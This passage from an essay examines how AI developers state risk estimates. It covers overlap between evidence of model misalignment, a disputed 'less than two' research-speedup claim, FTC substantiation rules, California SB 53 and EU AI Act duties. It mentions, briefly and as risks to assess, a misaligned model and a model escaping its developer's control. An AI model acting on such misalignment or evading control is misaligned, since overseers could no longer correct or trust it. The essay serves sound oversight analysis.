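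That may be right, but it depends on how much the four pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned in this way, and each piece on its own would cut the odds threefold. If the four are independent, they cut the odds 81-fold, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 1 percent. If they all depend on the same ability to notice misalignment, together they might cut the odds little more than one would, which would leave the chance near 25 percent. These numbers would be rough guesses, but Anthropic would have to say how much overlap it assumed to produce them.

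Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling. In the private version of the report, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

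METR was right about this. To claim that the factor had not reached two, Anthropic would have needed an upper limit below two, but 1.97 was only an estimate. Similarly, an estimate of ten failures in a million does not show that the true rate is below 11 in a million.

METR's estimates are very uncertain. Its main analysis found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

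An estimate like "about twice as fast, possibly 1.3 to 3 times" is more informative than "significantly faster" or "1.97 times." A deployer can make a risk rating similarly informative by giving a range, defining "low" in numbers, and naming the assumption that would change the range most. If nobody can defend a range even to within a factor of 100, the deployer should say so, because readers couldn't tell that from the word "low" alone.

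### What the law requires

American law already requires companies to have evidence for many of these claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and under its long-standing policy an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement mentions a certain level of proof, such as a test, the advertiser must have at least that much. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do and the cost of checking it. The FTC has no authority over banks, for which other regulators enforce the ban on deceptive practices, but its rule applies to a software company that builds and advertises the bank's agent.

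In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, the company had built the underlying model to classify academic writing, and independent testing found the tool 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado had advertised the tool for a much broader mix of text than its evidence covered. A deployer makes the same mistake by claiming a low failure rate for all users after testing only one kind of request.

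Because the rule requires evidence beforehand, a claim can break it and still turn out to be true. If the agent's developer advertises a failure rate of at most one in a million and only later runs the three million trials, finding no failures doesn't give the developer a reasonable basis for the earlier advertisement. METR could accept Anthropic's February conclusion because of later evidence, but an advertiser couldn't use later evidence to defend a claim it had already made.

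California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, deals more directly with statements like Anthropic's. It bars developers of frontier models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. These larger developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

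The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a mistaken rating of "low" would not by itself break the law. A company would still want records of its reasons. The law would not cover the bank's statements about unapproved payments, since the bank did not train a frontier model and the harm is far below the threshold. Congress could still replace laws like this one. Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 about a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law.

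The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Companies can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025 and Meta declined to sign. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on these models, or for giving the Commission misleading information, can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

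The code's chapter on safety and security requires a company to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining in detail why a model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. For example, if Anthropic argued that a model's risks were acceptable because its capabilities were limited, the report would have to describe the improvements that would invalidate that argument. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
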